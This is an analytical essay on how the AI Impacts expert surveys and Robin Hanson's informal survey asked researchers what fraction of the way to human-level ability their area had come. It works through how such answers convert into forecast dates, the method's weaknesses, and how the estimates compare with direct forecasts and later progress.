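# How far has your subfield come? The fraction-of-progress question in the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

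## The question and how an answer becomes a date

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which researchers who publish at leading machine learning and AI conferences estimate when AI will reach various levels of ability, and what will follow. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it with outside collaborators. Katja Grace, who leads the work, lists four rounds (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024) in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. The questions hardly change between rounds, and each respondent sees only a random subset of them. In one item, the fraction question, researchers estimate how far their own area of AI has come since they entered it, as a share of the whole distance to roughly human-level ability. A short calculation then converts that share into a date.

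Most of the dates people quote from the ESPAI come from direct forecasts, in which respondents estimate when a level of AI will exist or how likely it is to exist by a given time. The two recurring levels are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For HLMI, some respondents estimate the number of years until its probability reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent, and others estimate its probability in 10, 20 and 40 years.

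Respondents put FAOL much later than HLMI, although the two should arrive at about the same time because occupations consist largely of tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the 50 percent date for FAOL was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and they do not know why. Since the wording of a question can move the answer by decades, it makes sense to estimate the date in another way too. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team used three methods, hoping to reduce this kind of noise: the direct HLMI question, a sequence about occupations that ended in FAOL, and the fraction question, which they called an "outside view" approximation.

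An outside view is a forecast based on past progress or similar cases, leaving aside the details of the case at hand. The economist Robin Hanson used the term for this calculation in a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, after guessing that his subfield of AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance in twenty years. The main alternative is to reason from first principles, for example from the computing power of the human brain and the supply of training data. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) contrasts the two approaches and prefers first principles for anything AI cannot yet do.

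### The wording in 2022

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has the fraction question in a block labelled "HLMI Outside view". HLMI appears nowhere else in the block. The block shares the position "4 of 7" in the survey with two others, on the causes of AI progress and on disagreements among researchers, so a respondent probably saw only one of the three.

The block opens with "Which AI research area have you worked in for the longest time?" and a blank line for the answer, so respondents define the area themselves. One person may write "machine learning" and a colleague "speech recognition", and the two will then be judging how far very different areas have come.

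Respondents next enter the number of years they have worked in that area. The area they have worked in longest may not be the one they work in now. A researcher who worked in computer vision from 2000 to 2010 and then moved on would enter 10 years, but would then judge progress from 2000 to 2022. The calculation would treat 22 years of progress as if it had taken 10, so the resulting date would be too early.

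Respondents then consider three levels of advancement:

- A, the state of the area when they started working in it
- B, its state now
- C, the state at which AI software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area"

In the fraction question itself, AI Impacts asked what percentage of the distance from A to C the area had covered by B. It gave no unit of distance, so each respondent had to choose one. The answer also depends on how much distance the respondent thinks remains, so it is not purely a report on the past. Hanson's label therefore fits only in part, because the method extrapolates a past rate, but that rate depends on an insider's guess about how hard the remaining work will be.

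Level C is a much lower bar than HLMI. It covers the tasks of one area instead of every task, and it requires only "roughly human level" performance, with no condition on cost, while HLMI requires machines to do the tasks "better and more cheaply". A speech recognition researcher who reports 80 percent is saying that machines transcribe speech nearly as well as people do, and could still think HLMI is a century away. For some areas it is hard to say what C would mean. Optimization and learning theory, for example, both appeared among the answers in 2016, and neither has an obvious human performer to match.

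Last, respondents divide their time in the area into two halves and say whether progress was faster in the first half, faster in the second, or "about the same". Choosing the second half counts as reporting acceleration. This answer is not used in the basic calculation, but it matters a lot for whether to believe the result.

### From a fraction to a date

Let *t* be the years worked and *f* the fraction covered, and count the whole distance from A to C as 1. The average rate so far is *f*/*t* per year, and the distance left is 1 − *f*. If the area keeps to that rate, the time remaining is

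(1 − *f*) ÷ (*f*/*t*) = *t*/*f* − *t*

The implied time is *t*/*f* − *t*, where *t*/*f* is the total time needed at the observed pace and subtracting *t* removes the time that has already passed. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) follows the same steps for the older surveys, then subtracts the years between each survey and 2020 so that all the results are measured from 2020.

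Four possible answers, with dates for someone responding in 2022:

| Years worked (*t*) | Fraction covered (*f*) | Whole journey (*t*/*f*) | Implied time (*t*/*f* − *t*) | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 400 years | 380 years | 2402 |
| 20 | 10% | 200 years | 180 years | 2202 |
| 5 | 10% | 50 years | 45 years | 2067 |
| 5 | 20% | 25 years | 20 years | 2042 |

The two veterans' answers differ by only five percentage points, a gap too small for anyone to estimate reliably, but their dates are two centuries apart because *f* is in the denominator. A veteran who answers 4 percent instead of 5 gets 480 years, and one who answers 6 percent gets 313. For someone who answers 20 percent after five years, a point either way changes the result by little more than a year.

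Short careers also make the implied date more sensitive to small errors in the answer. Suppose an area has moved at a steady pace and has 80 years to go. Someone who entered 20 years ago should report 20 percent, or 20 years out of 100. Someone who entered five years ago should report about 6 percent, or 5 years out of 85. Both answers imply 80 more years, but a one-point error changes the first person's result to about 75 or 85 years and the second's to about 68 or 97. People also tend to round. If the second person rounds to 5 percent, the implied time is 95 years, and if they round to 10, it is 45. This matters in practice because the median respondent in the 2023 survey had worked in their area for five years, according to Grace and colleagues. Five years is also short enough that one unusually fast or slow stretch could determine the rate projected for the next half century.

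The question doesn't specify a unit for measuring progress, which adds to the noise in the answers. In an invented example, machines go from getting 40 percent of words wrong to 20 percent over a researcher's ten years in speech recognition, while people get 5 percent wrong. Measured in percentage points, the area has covered 20 of the 35 points to human level, or 57 percent, which implies another 7.5 years. Measured in halvings of the error rate, it has completed one of three, which implies another 20 years. The researcher could correctly answer using either measure.

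The formula doesn't work at the extremes. An answer of 0 percent has no finite implied time, an answer of 100 percent gives zero, and a higher answer gives a negative number. AI Impacts left out answers of 100 percent or more because it wanted to study areas that still had some way to go. That is reasonable, but it removes the fastest areas and so makes the typical result somewhat later. The median summarizes such data better than the mean because very small fractions imply very long times. The four implied times in the table have a mean of 156 years and a median of 113. Adding one more veteran who answers 1 percent, which implies 1,980 years, raises the mean to 521 but the median only to 180.

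### Two assumptions

The result is a date for one area. To get a date for human-level AI, AI Impacts assumes that AI keeps progressing at the average rate people have observed so far, and that human-level AI arrives when the median area reaches human level.

If progress speeds up, the true date is earlier than the implied one, and if progress slows down, it is later. The correction can be very large. Suppose a researcher reports 10 percent in twenty years, for an implied time of 180 years, and the area covered 2.5 percent in the first decade and 7.5 percent in the second. If the area holds its recent pace, it needs 120 more years. If each decade keeps bringing three times the progress of the one before, the next two bring 22.5 and 67.5 percent, and the area covers the remaining 90 percent in 20 years. If the two decades were reversed and progress kept falling by two thirds each decade, the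 area would never get much beyond 11 percent. Answers to the question about the two halves would distinguish this last case from the others, but not a threefold speed-up from a slight one, so they would show the direction of the correction but not its size.

Grace and colleagues report that most respondents in 2023 saw faster progress in the second half of their time in the field. AI Impacts points out that if the recent acceleration is not typical of future progress, the longer times implied by experienced researchers' answers may be the better guide, since they average over slow years as well as fast ones.

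Erdil argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already performs with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks it cannot perform at all. Scores on a hard benchmark tend to stay near zero and then climb, so a line through the early points can put success decades or centuries too late. If Erdil is right, the constant-rate assumption is weakest where respondents report tiny fractions. A small change in the answer also moves the implied date most in those cases, so an implied time of 380 years deserves much less trust than one of 20.

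The assumption about the median area can also make the date too early or too late. If the four rows of the table are four areas of AI, with 20, 45, 180 and 380 years to go, the median is 113 years. The wait would be 20 years if people were willing to call the result human-level AI once the fastest area reached human level, 180 if three of the four areas had to reach it, and 380 if all four did. HLMI covers every task, so it strictly requires all four. Using the median therefore gives an earlier date than the definition of HLMI would allow, at least if the areas advance independently.

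AI Impacts adds that some areas important to human-level AI may not exist yet, in which case no respondent could have reported on them. Such gaps could mean later dates, although new abilities sometimes appear quickly. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, and notes that programming, mathematics and question answering, all prominent by 2025, are missing from it.

The areas are also not independent, which is the best reason to think that a few fast ones could suffice. If one of them is AI research itself, human-level ability there would speed up all the rest, so both assumptions would fail and the dates would be earlier. Something like this may have begun. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible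 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate covers only one company and does not measure the distance to human level in a research area. But if the average rate doubled permanently in every area, every implied time in the table would halve, from 380 years to 190 for the slowest area and from 20 to 10 for the fastest.

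## Robin Hanson's informal survey, 2012 to 2017

Robin Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames Research Center, before he became an economist. In 2012 he returned to Uncertainty in AI (UAI), a conference for work based on probability. Of the demonstrations there, he was most impressed by a program that watched short videos and wrote sentences about them. Human judges rated about 27 percent of its sentences as true, and thought about 8 percent described a salient event in the video. Hanson considered this good progress on a very hard problem, with a long way to go. His guess of 5 to 10 percent in twenty years was for probability-related areas, the ones he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration over those twenty years, and he thought progress had slowed over thirty, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

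A few other people at UAI with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with him. Over the next five years, Hanson put the same question to experts, most with similar experience, whom he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and he added their answers to his post. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects the answers in a table. In the version below, the last column assumes that each area keeps its average pace.

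| Year | Expert | Area | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | Steady | 2192–2392 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 2392 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 2192 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | After 3993 |
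| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 2093 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | Passed |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3994 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular area | 5% | No answer | 2395 |
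| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 2395 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | Passed |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 2196 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 2396 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | After 5997 |

Experts in neighbouring areas sometimes gave very different answers. Faltings and Kautz both thought computers had reached human level twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, put her area at 10 percent. They may have had different tasks in mind, since a program can solve a well-specified timetabling problem far faster than any person but be unable to work out what the timetable's users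 need. On language, Cardie's 20 percent and Kautz's 10 percent imply dates for reaching human level that are a century apart. Meese studies human vision, so his 5 percent may describe how well scientists understand it rather than how well machines can see.

In 2014, Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, gave Hanson a fairly informative description of the state of the art, but it doesn't fit the table because it is hard to convert into a percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He thought search engines had far surpassed people at retrieving relevant pages, but that deeper question answering still had far to go.

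Hanson asked people to judge a field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier because, he argued, it is otherwise easy to look back and define an area around whatever went well. Someone in 2013 could pick web search, which barely existed in 1993, and report great progress. Using the earlier definition keeps areas that disappointed in the sample. The ESPAI has no such rule, so its respondents can name an area that exists only because of recent success.

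But the rule can't correct for who happened to be at the same events as Hanson. He asked so few people that one or two different encounters could have changed the result quite a lot.

### From fifteen answers to 372 years

AI Impacts calculated that the median answer implies human-level AI 372 years after 2020, in 2392. This matches Mitchell's answer, which gives 380 years, less the eight that had passed by 2020. Hers is the middle answer when the fifteen in the table are ranked by the time remaining, with the two on constraint satisfaction counted as the shortest.

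Five people answered 5 percent, which makes the median look more stable than it is. The next shorter estimate comes from the UAI attendees, who count as one respondent although there were several, and the list leaves out Hanson's own guess. If Hanson and three attendees were each counted separately at 7.5 percent, the median would drop from 372 years to about 239. The survey therefore supports an estimate of a few centuries at the average pace, but not a much more precise one.

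In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy run by emulated human brains, Hanson wrote that at the pace researchers had seen, half of AI's subfields would reach human level in about two to four centuries. This matches his original guess, which implies 180 to 380 years. He expected broadly capable human-level AI to take longer, because it probably needs human-level ability in most subfields, not just half.

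How much longer depends on whether "most" includes the three slowest areas. Going by the table, the other twelve of the fifteen answers imply human level by 2396, only four years after the median date. The answers for the three slowest areas, computer-assisted training, grasping and explanation, imply waits of roughly two to four thousand years.

The experts disagreed about whether progress had been steady. Of the nine who addressed this in their answers, out of fifteen, four reported acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown. AI Impacts still states in its summary of the survey that only one person observed acceleration, in the slowest-moving subfield. That was true when it published the page in December 2014, when only Dollar had reported acceleration, but Kelley, Kautz and Legault have since reported it too.

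No one reported acceleration in 2012. Kelley saw it only in the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault in the previous five. During those years, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, became the main approach in much of AI. A twenty-year average taken in 2016 gives those years little weight, which makes sense only if the acceleration was temporary.

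### Why Hanson trusted the answers

Hanson thought the recent advances in AI were a passing boom. In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still expected human-level AI to be at least a century away and perhaps several. He pointed out that each earlier boom had also produced demonstrations that amazed people at the time, and he did not think AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was unusual compared with those.

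When asked directly, AI researchers usually give much shorter estimates than Hanson's century or more. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, put their typical answer of about fifty years to him in Bergal (2019). He replied that people are inconsistent, since they give much later dates for the loss of most jobs than for HLMI.

His explanation comes from construal-level theory, a psychological theory of how people think about near and distant things. People judge distant, abstract matters with simple theories and too much confidence, neglecting messy details, but they see the difficulties in things close at hand. Hanson compared this to expecting a happy marriage some day while being unsure whether a current relationship will survive the week. Forecasting "AI in general" is a distant, abstract judgment. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one set of problems knows which of them remain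 unsolved, so Hanson considered that researcher's report of progress a better basis for projection.

This is a decent reason to trust researchers more about their own areas than about AI as a whole. It is less convincing for the fraction question, which also requires them to guess how much work remains. That work is far off too, and long familiarity with the obstacles could make researchers too pessimistic about it.

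Hanson also expected few surprises, because he thought innovation mostly consists of many small steps. His main evidence was that in every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations. If AI progress is similar, and the average wait is two centuries, the actual wait should be close to that. If AI could instead arrive in a single leap at any time, the same average would mean roughly a 1-in-200 chance each year, which he agreed would be high enough to prepare for.

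He made all of this conditional on the problems, tools, people and incentives staying broadly similar. "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant", he told AI Impacts.

### The objection from computing power

Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, argued that researchers' tools had never stayed the same in the relevant sense, because computing power had grown exponentially throughout. He based his argument on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run consequences of AI.

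Xu began with compound interest. If an investor's goal is to turn one dollar into $10 billion at 10 percent a year, it takes about 241 years. The first $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, takes 217 years, and the other $9 billion takes 24 more. An investor who waited for the first tenth and multiplied by ten would expect to need 2,174 years, nine times the actual figure. The investor can avoid this mistake by counting tenfold increases instead of dollars. The first of the ten increases takes 24 years, and multiplying that by ten gives the right answer.

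He then asked how much computing power would be available after 372 more years of the trends behind the survey answers:

1. If the world economy grows by 3.5 percent a year, it becomes about 10^5 times larger. Spending on the largest training run, the process of fitting a single AI model to data, grows by the same factor if its share of the economy is constant.
2. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, it falls tenfold about 48 times, so each dollar buys 10^48 times more.
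3. Multiplying the two gives 10^53 times more computing power for one training run.
4. GPT-3, a leading language model when Xu was writing, took about 10^23 operations to train. The largest run would therefore use about 10^76.

If anything, this is conservative, since Xu left out the rising share of the economy spent on AI computing. All the energy that has ever reached the Earth could not power that many operations, at least with ordinary irreversible computing, for which physics sets a minimum energy per operation. Xu knew that the price trend would hit physical limits long before then. He argued that the evolution of animals and humans produced human intelligence with vastly less computation, so an extrapolation that puts human-level AI after 10^76 operations is probably wrong.

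He thought it wrongly treated a percentage of progress as something that grows steadily while the inputs grow exponentially. He expected researchers' estimates to rise much faster near the end. People would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human level, even though chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of evolution's timespan and more than 90 percent of the growth in brain size.

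One reply is that computing power may not be the bottleneck. If nobody knows how to build human-level AI even with unlimited hardware, then the 10^76 operations are simply the amount available when someone works it out. This would defend the 372-year figure, but it fits poorly with Hanson's suggestion elsewhere that there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, most of them hard to explore until better hardware arrives. On that view, progress in algorithms depends largely on progress in hardware.

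Hanson could instead accept the conclusion that human-level AI needs tens of further tenfold increases in computing power. Some of his writing suggests this view, because he has converted three centuries of AI progress into about twenty doublings of the world economy. His estimate would then be more about how much inputs must grow than about how many years that will take. But he would also have to believe that human researchers are enormously less efficient than blind evolution at producing intelligence, which seems unlikely.

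I think Xu's argument is strong against the estimate of 372 years, but it does not establish another date. If computing power stopped growing in a few decades, progress could stall well short of human level, and the wait could still be long. The argument is also weaker against shorter estimates. For the 142 years implied by the most senior respondents in 2016, Xu got 10^43 operations, which he considered extremely high but more arguable.

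### Hanson's later estimates

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson later put his own median at roughly 2150, much earlier than 2392. His uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years. The piece is undated, but it describes GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the demonstrations then making news, which suggests about 2022 or 2023.

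The new median of 2150 is more than sixty years earlier than the earliest date in the range in *The Age of Em*, although the two do not estimate quite the same thing. The book's range was for conventional AI research, while the new median also covers brain emulation, which Hanson thought slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. He also gave a different argument for the new date, which was that AI's share of what the world economy pays to workers and machines was tiny and had been rising very slowly.

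Hanson's most recent statement on the subject appears to be *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog that must date from about late 2023, because it equates 73.3 years from the time of writing with 2097. He argues that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. He expects falling fertility to make the population peak in perhaps thirty years, the economy to shrink with it, and innovation to "grind to a halt", possibly for centuries.

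To estimate how much innovation remains, Hanson assumed that the economy doubles every 24 years until it peaks, then halves at regular intervals forever. The declining economy's total output is finite, so it can be expressed as the number of years a growing economy would take to produce the same amount. With a halving time of 60 years, this is about 43 years, which brings the total to 73 when added to the 30 years before the peak. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give totals of 58 and 92. Hanson concluded that the world had less than about sixty to ninety years' worth of innovation left before the pause, and that reaching human-level AI by then would be "quite a challenge".

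This makes a long implied time much more discouraging than it was in 2012. If an area needs 380 more years of progress at the old rate and the world will produce only 90 years' worth before the pause, the area will arrive after the pause, whenever that ends, rather than in 2392. Hanson's median of 2150 also falls after the deadline.

Current forecasts are very far from this. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, the more cautious of the two guests, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected superintelligence in 2027.

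### How the fields have fared

Some of the answers are now old enough to check. If progress had continued at the reported pace, analogical reasoning would have risen from Mitchell's 5 percent to 8.5 percent by 2026. Language would have reached 33 percent by Cardie's estimate and 15 percent by Kautz's, and robotic grasping would still be under 2 percent.

Mitchell is known for Copycat, a program she developed with Douglas Hofstadter to solve puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" In an informal trial about a decade after her answer, an OpenAI language model solved nine of ten such puzzles. The puzzles are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and analogical reasoning covers much more than letter strings. Broader evidence comes from the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says in a passage quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *The Age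 of Wonders and Terrors* that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Finding a proof often involves noticing that a problem resembles one solved in another area. It is hard to see how machines could do this so well if they had covered only 8.5 percent of the distance to human-level analogy.

The answers on language look worse still. In 1993 researchers in natural language processing were working on tasks such as parsing sentences, translating them and answering questions about them. Current models do all of these about as well as people, and they also do many things the field was not aiming at then. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of thirty-five did. That is one person's judgement, and many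 of his former colleagues disliked it. But even if he is wrong by a factor of two, 33 percent seems far too low, and 15 percent more so.

Forecasters have kept making this kind of mistake over much shorter periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. They still did better than superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

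Robotic grasping is the field where a low number has held up best. According to Patel's summary, Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, so he evidently doesn't think AI can do this yet. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* lists robust robotics and work in unpredictable physical settings as still difficult to automate, and Aaronson still has no robot to unload his dishwasher. Even so, a field less than 2 percent of the way to human level should not be a year or so from folding laundry at human speed. The acceleration that Dollar reported in 2014 seems to have continued.

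## The 2016 survey: the same method with a larger sample

By January 2015 Hanson had eight usable answers, and they conflicted with the dates AI experts gave when asked directly. As Grace (2015) explained in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, experts put human-level AI thirty or forty years away. Yet most said their own areas had covered only 5 or 10 percent of the distance in twenty years, with little sign of acceleration, and at that pace the whole distance would take centuries.

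Grace listed nine possible explanations, some of which concern how Hanson got his answers. He asked only a few people, and they may have worked in slow-moving areas or been hard to impress. He also asked them in conversation, and something about him may have led them to be modest or to agree with him, since their answers matched his own view. The people willing to answer his question may also differ from those willing to name a date.

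Other explanations concern the questions. People who estimate directly when a project will finish tend to be far too optimistic, so thirty or forty years may be too short. Either question could be too hard for its answers to mean anything. Researchers might also expect progress to grow by a steady percentage each year without calling that acceleration, in which case a slow twenty years could precede a fast forty.

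Both sets of answers may also have been right. Progress in a few fast-moving areas might be enough to produce human-level AI, or researchers might expect progress to speed up for reasons that their reports of past progress don't include.

A larger survey can test the explanations about Hanson's sample and his influence. If a hundred researchers answered the same question on a website and their answers still implied a wait of centuries, neither his sample nor his influence could be the main cause. More respondents can't settle whether direct forecasts are too optimistic or whether progress in a few fast areas would be enough, because that depends on what AI goes on to do. To investigate that, Grace suggested trying both kinds of question on similar predictions that could be checked sooner.

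### Answers from 107 researchers

Grace and her collaborators ran the larger survey in May and June 2016. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports that 352 of them, or 21 percent, responded. Of these, 111 answered the fraction question.

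The wording in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* is almost the same as in 2022. One important difference from Hanson's version is that respondents judged progress since they entered their area instead of over a fixed twenty years. They also answered confidentially online, and they all came from machine learning. None named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, two of the areas in Hanson's list.

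Asya Bergal analysed the answers for AI Impacts in April 2020. She left out the four respondents who reported 100 percent or more and applied the formula to the other 107. The median implied time was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

| Respondents | Number | Implied years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in their area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
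| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years (part of the 38) | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Broad areas, such as "machine learning" | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow areas, such as "robotics" | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

Leaving out the four fastest answers made little difference to the overall result, because restoring them at the bottom of the ranking would move the median down by only two places out of 107. At the top of the ranking, four respondents' answers implied waits of more than 1,000 years.

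The numbers for broad and narrow areas can't both be right, because they add up to 139. The counts of very long answers do add up, with three from broad areas and one from a narrow area, so Bergal may have divided the respondents correctly and misreported the size of one group. The 69 for broad areas may be a copying error, because it is also the number of respondents with under ten years' experience. If so, the broad group had 37 people.

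The order of those two medians is also odd. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level only when its parts do, its date should be the later one, but it is 12 years earlier. People may be more optimistic about a general goal than about specific ones, as they are about HLMI compared with FAOL. Career length could also explain the order, because someone who wrote "deep learning" in 2016 had probably not worked in it for long, and the table shows that recent entrants' answers imply much earlier dates.

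Sixty-seven percent of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, as did most respondents in every group in the table. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine who addressed the point said the same. The larger sample therefore removes one part of Grace's puzzle, the lack of reported acceleration. This result also means that most respondents would consider their own implied date too late if they expected the recent pace to last.

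### Why experienced researchers imply later dates

Hanson suspected that experience explained the difference between the two surveys. In February 2020 he asked AI Impacts to limit the 2016 sample to people with at least twenty years in their field, as he had done in his own survey. That raised the median from 36 years to 142, still well below his 372.

The 142-year median comes from only eight people, one of whose answers implied more than 1,000 years. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so replacing one or two people could move it by decades. The comparison between the 69 respondents with under ten years' experience and the 38 with more is much more reliable. It leaves little doubt that experienced researchers' answers implied later dates, though the size of the effect after twenty years of experience is very uncertain.

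The remaining gap between these eight veterans and Hanson's experts is smaller than it looks. Someone who had spent exactly twenty years in an area by 2016, with 146 years still to go, would have answered 12 percent, while Hanson's median expert answered 5 percent. Two groups could easily differ by that much because they worked in different areas or had different ideas of what human level requires.

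AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. If most progress happened recently, newcomers have seen only the fast years, while veterans average over the slow ones too. Alternatively, newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent progress.

Recent acceleration surely explains part of the gap, but it can't easily explain one this large. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran work in the same area and agree about its current state and how much work remains. The veteran has seen all the progress the newcomer has, plus whatever came before, so the veteran's percentage must be at least as high. A newcomer with four years in the area and an implied time of 28 years from 2016, the median for that group, would have answered 12.5 percent. A veteran of 22 years would then have to answer at least that, which implies at most 154 years.

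The veterans' actual median was 146 years from 2016, very close to that limit. For both people in the example to be right, the area must have covered less than 1 percent of the distance in the veteran's first eighteen years and about 12 percent in the last four. Few people would describe speech recognition or machine translation that way. If the newcomer had worked in the area for five years instead of four, the two answers could not both be right, however much progress had accelerated.

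A simpler possibility is that people give roughly the same percentage however long they have been in the field. The question supplies no unit of distance, so "a bit over a tenth" may be a natural answer for anyone who thinks their area has made real progress but has far to go. If everyone answers 13 percent, the implied time is always 6.7 times the years worked:

| Years worked | Implied time if everyone answers 13% | Group in the survey | Median from 2016 |
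|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 years | Under 10 years | 28 years |
| 13 | 87 years | At least 10 years | 90 years |
| 22 | 147 years | At least 20 years | 146 years |

AI Impacts does not report years worked, so the figures in this table are guesses at what is typical of each group, and the close fit is only suggestive. But if people do answer this way, the implied date depends mostly on how long respondents have been working, and we can learn very little about AI from it. Hanson's fixed period of twenty years would not solve the problem, since it would just give everyone a similarly long wait.

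In the 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues also tested whether researchers' direct forecasts for HLMI depended on seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD. The forecast wait was about 10 percent longer for each additional standard deviation of seniority, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experienced researchers were therefore not noticeably more pessimistic about AI in general, even though their answers about their own areas implied a much longer wait.

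Hanson could explain this with construal-level theory, but the same pattern would appear if everyone gave similar percentages and the formula multiplied them by different career lengths.

Either way, the median of 36 years depends heavily on who replied. The median respondent was six years into their career. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a random sample of people who had not replied. Grace and colleagues considered this difference small, and it hardly affects direct forecasts, which barely vary with seniority. But on the fraction question, a more complete sample would probably have implied a later date.

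### The match with direct forecasts

When the team asked for the number of years until HLMI was 50 percent likely, the median answer was 40 years, or 2056. The fraction question implies exactly the same year. But this was only one of four ways in which the team asked for direct forecasts, and the others gave later dates. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports the medians:

| What respondents estimated | Median answer in 2016 |
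|---|---|
| Years until HLMI is 50% likely | 40 years |
| Probability of HLMI within 40 years | 30% |
| Years until FAOL is 50% likely | 90 years |
| Probability of FAOL within 50 years | 3% |
| Implied time from the fraction question | 40 years |

Respondents who thought about occupations put the automation of AI research 50 years away. Other respondents gave a date ten years earlier for machines doing every task, which would include AI research.

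The aggregate HLMI forecast, which combines the answers to both wordings, gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years and a 10 percent chance within nine. The aggregate FAOL forecast reached 50 percent only after 122 years, three times as long as the fraction question implied. The time implied by the fraction question is therefore close to the HLMI forecast but much shorter than the FAOL one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the HLMI results are far more widely reported than the FAOL results.

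Still, the match with HLMI helps with Grace's puzzle by showing that asking about past progress does not in itself produce estimates of several centuries. The conflict she noticed in 2015 therefore came largely from which people Hanson asked. His presence can't fully explain their long timelines, because the eight veterans in 2016 also implied more than a century without ever talking to him. The puzzle remains for researchers like them, because their reports of progress imply a much longer wait than senior researchers give when asked directly.

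The match is weaker evidence that 2056 is a good estimate. HLMI is a much higher bar than human level in one area, so it should come later than the implied date. Most respondents reported acceleration, so their direct forecasts should be earlier than a projection at the average pace. The medians could agree because these two effects happened to cancel out.

Direct forecasts are also too unstable for agreement to the exact year to mean much. The aggregate forecast was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America, so the dates would not have matched with a different mix of respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* also reports that when researchers surveyed a group of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, the group's aggregate date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

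When asked directly for a date, machine learning researchers gave answers similar to those of other experts. Grace and colleagues compare the researchers' median of 2057 (the same 40-year answer, counted from 2017) with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave 2061 and roboticists 2065. There is no similar comparison for the fraction question, where the choice of area could matter much more.

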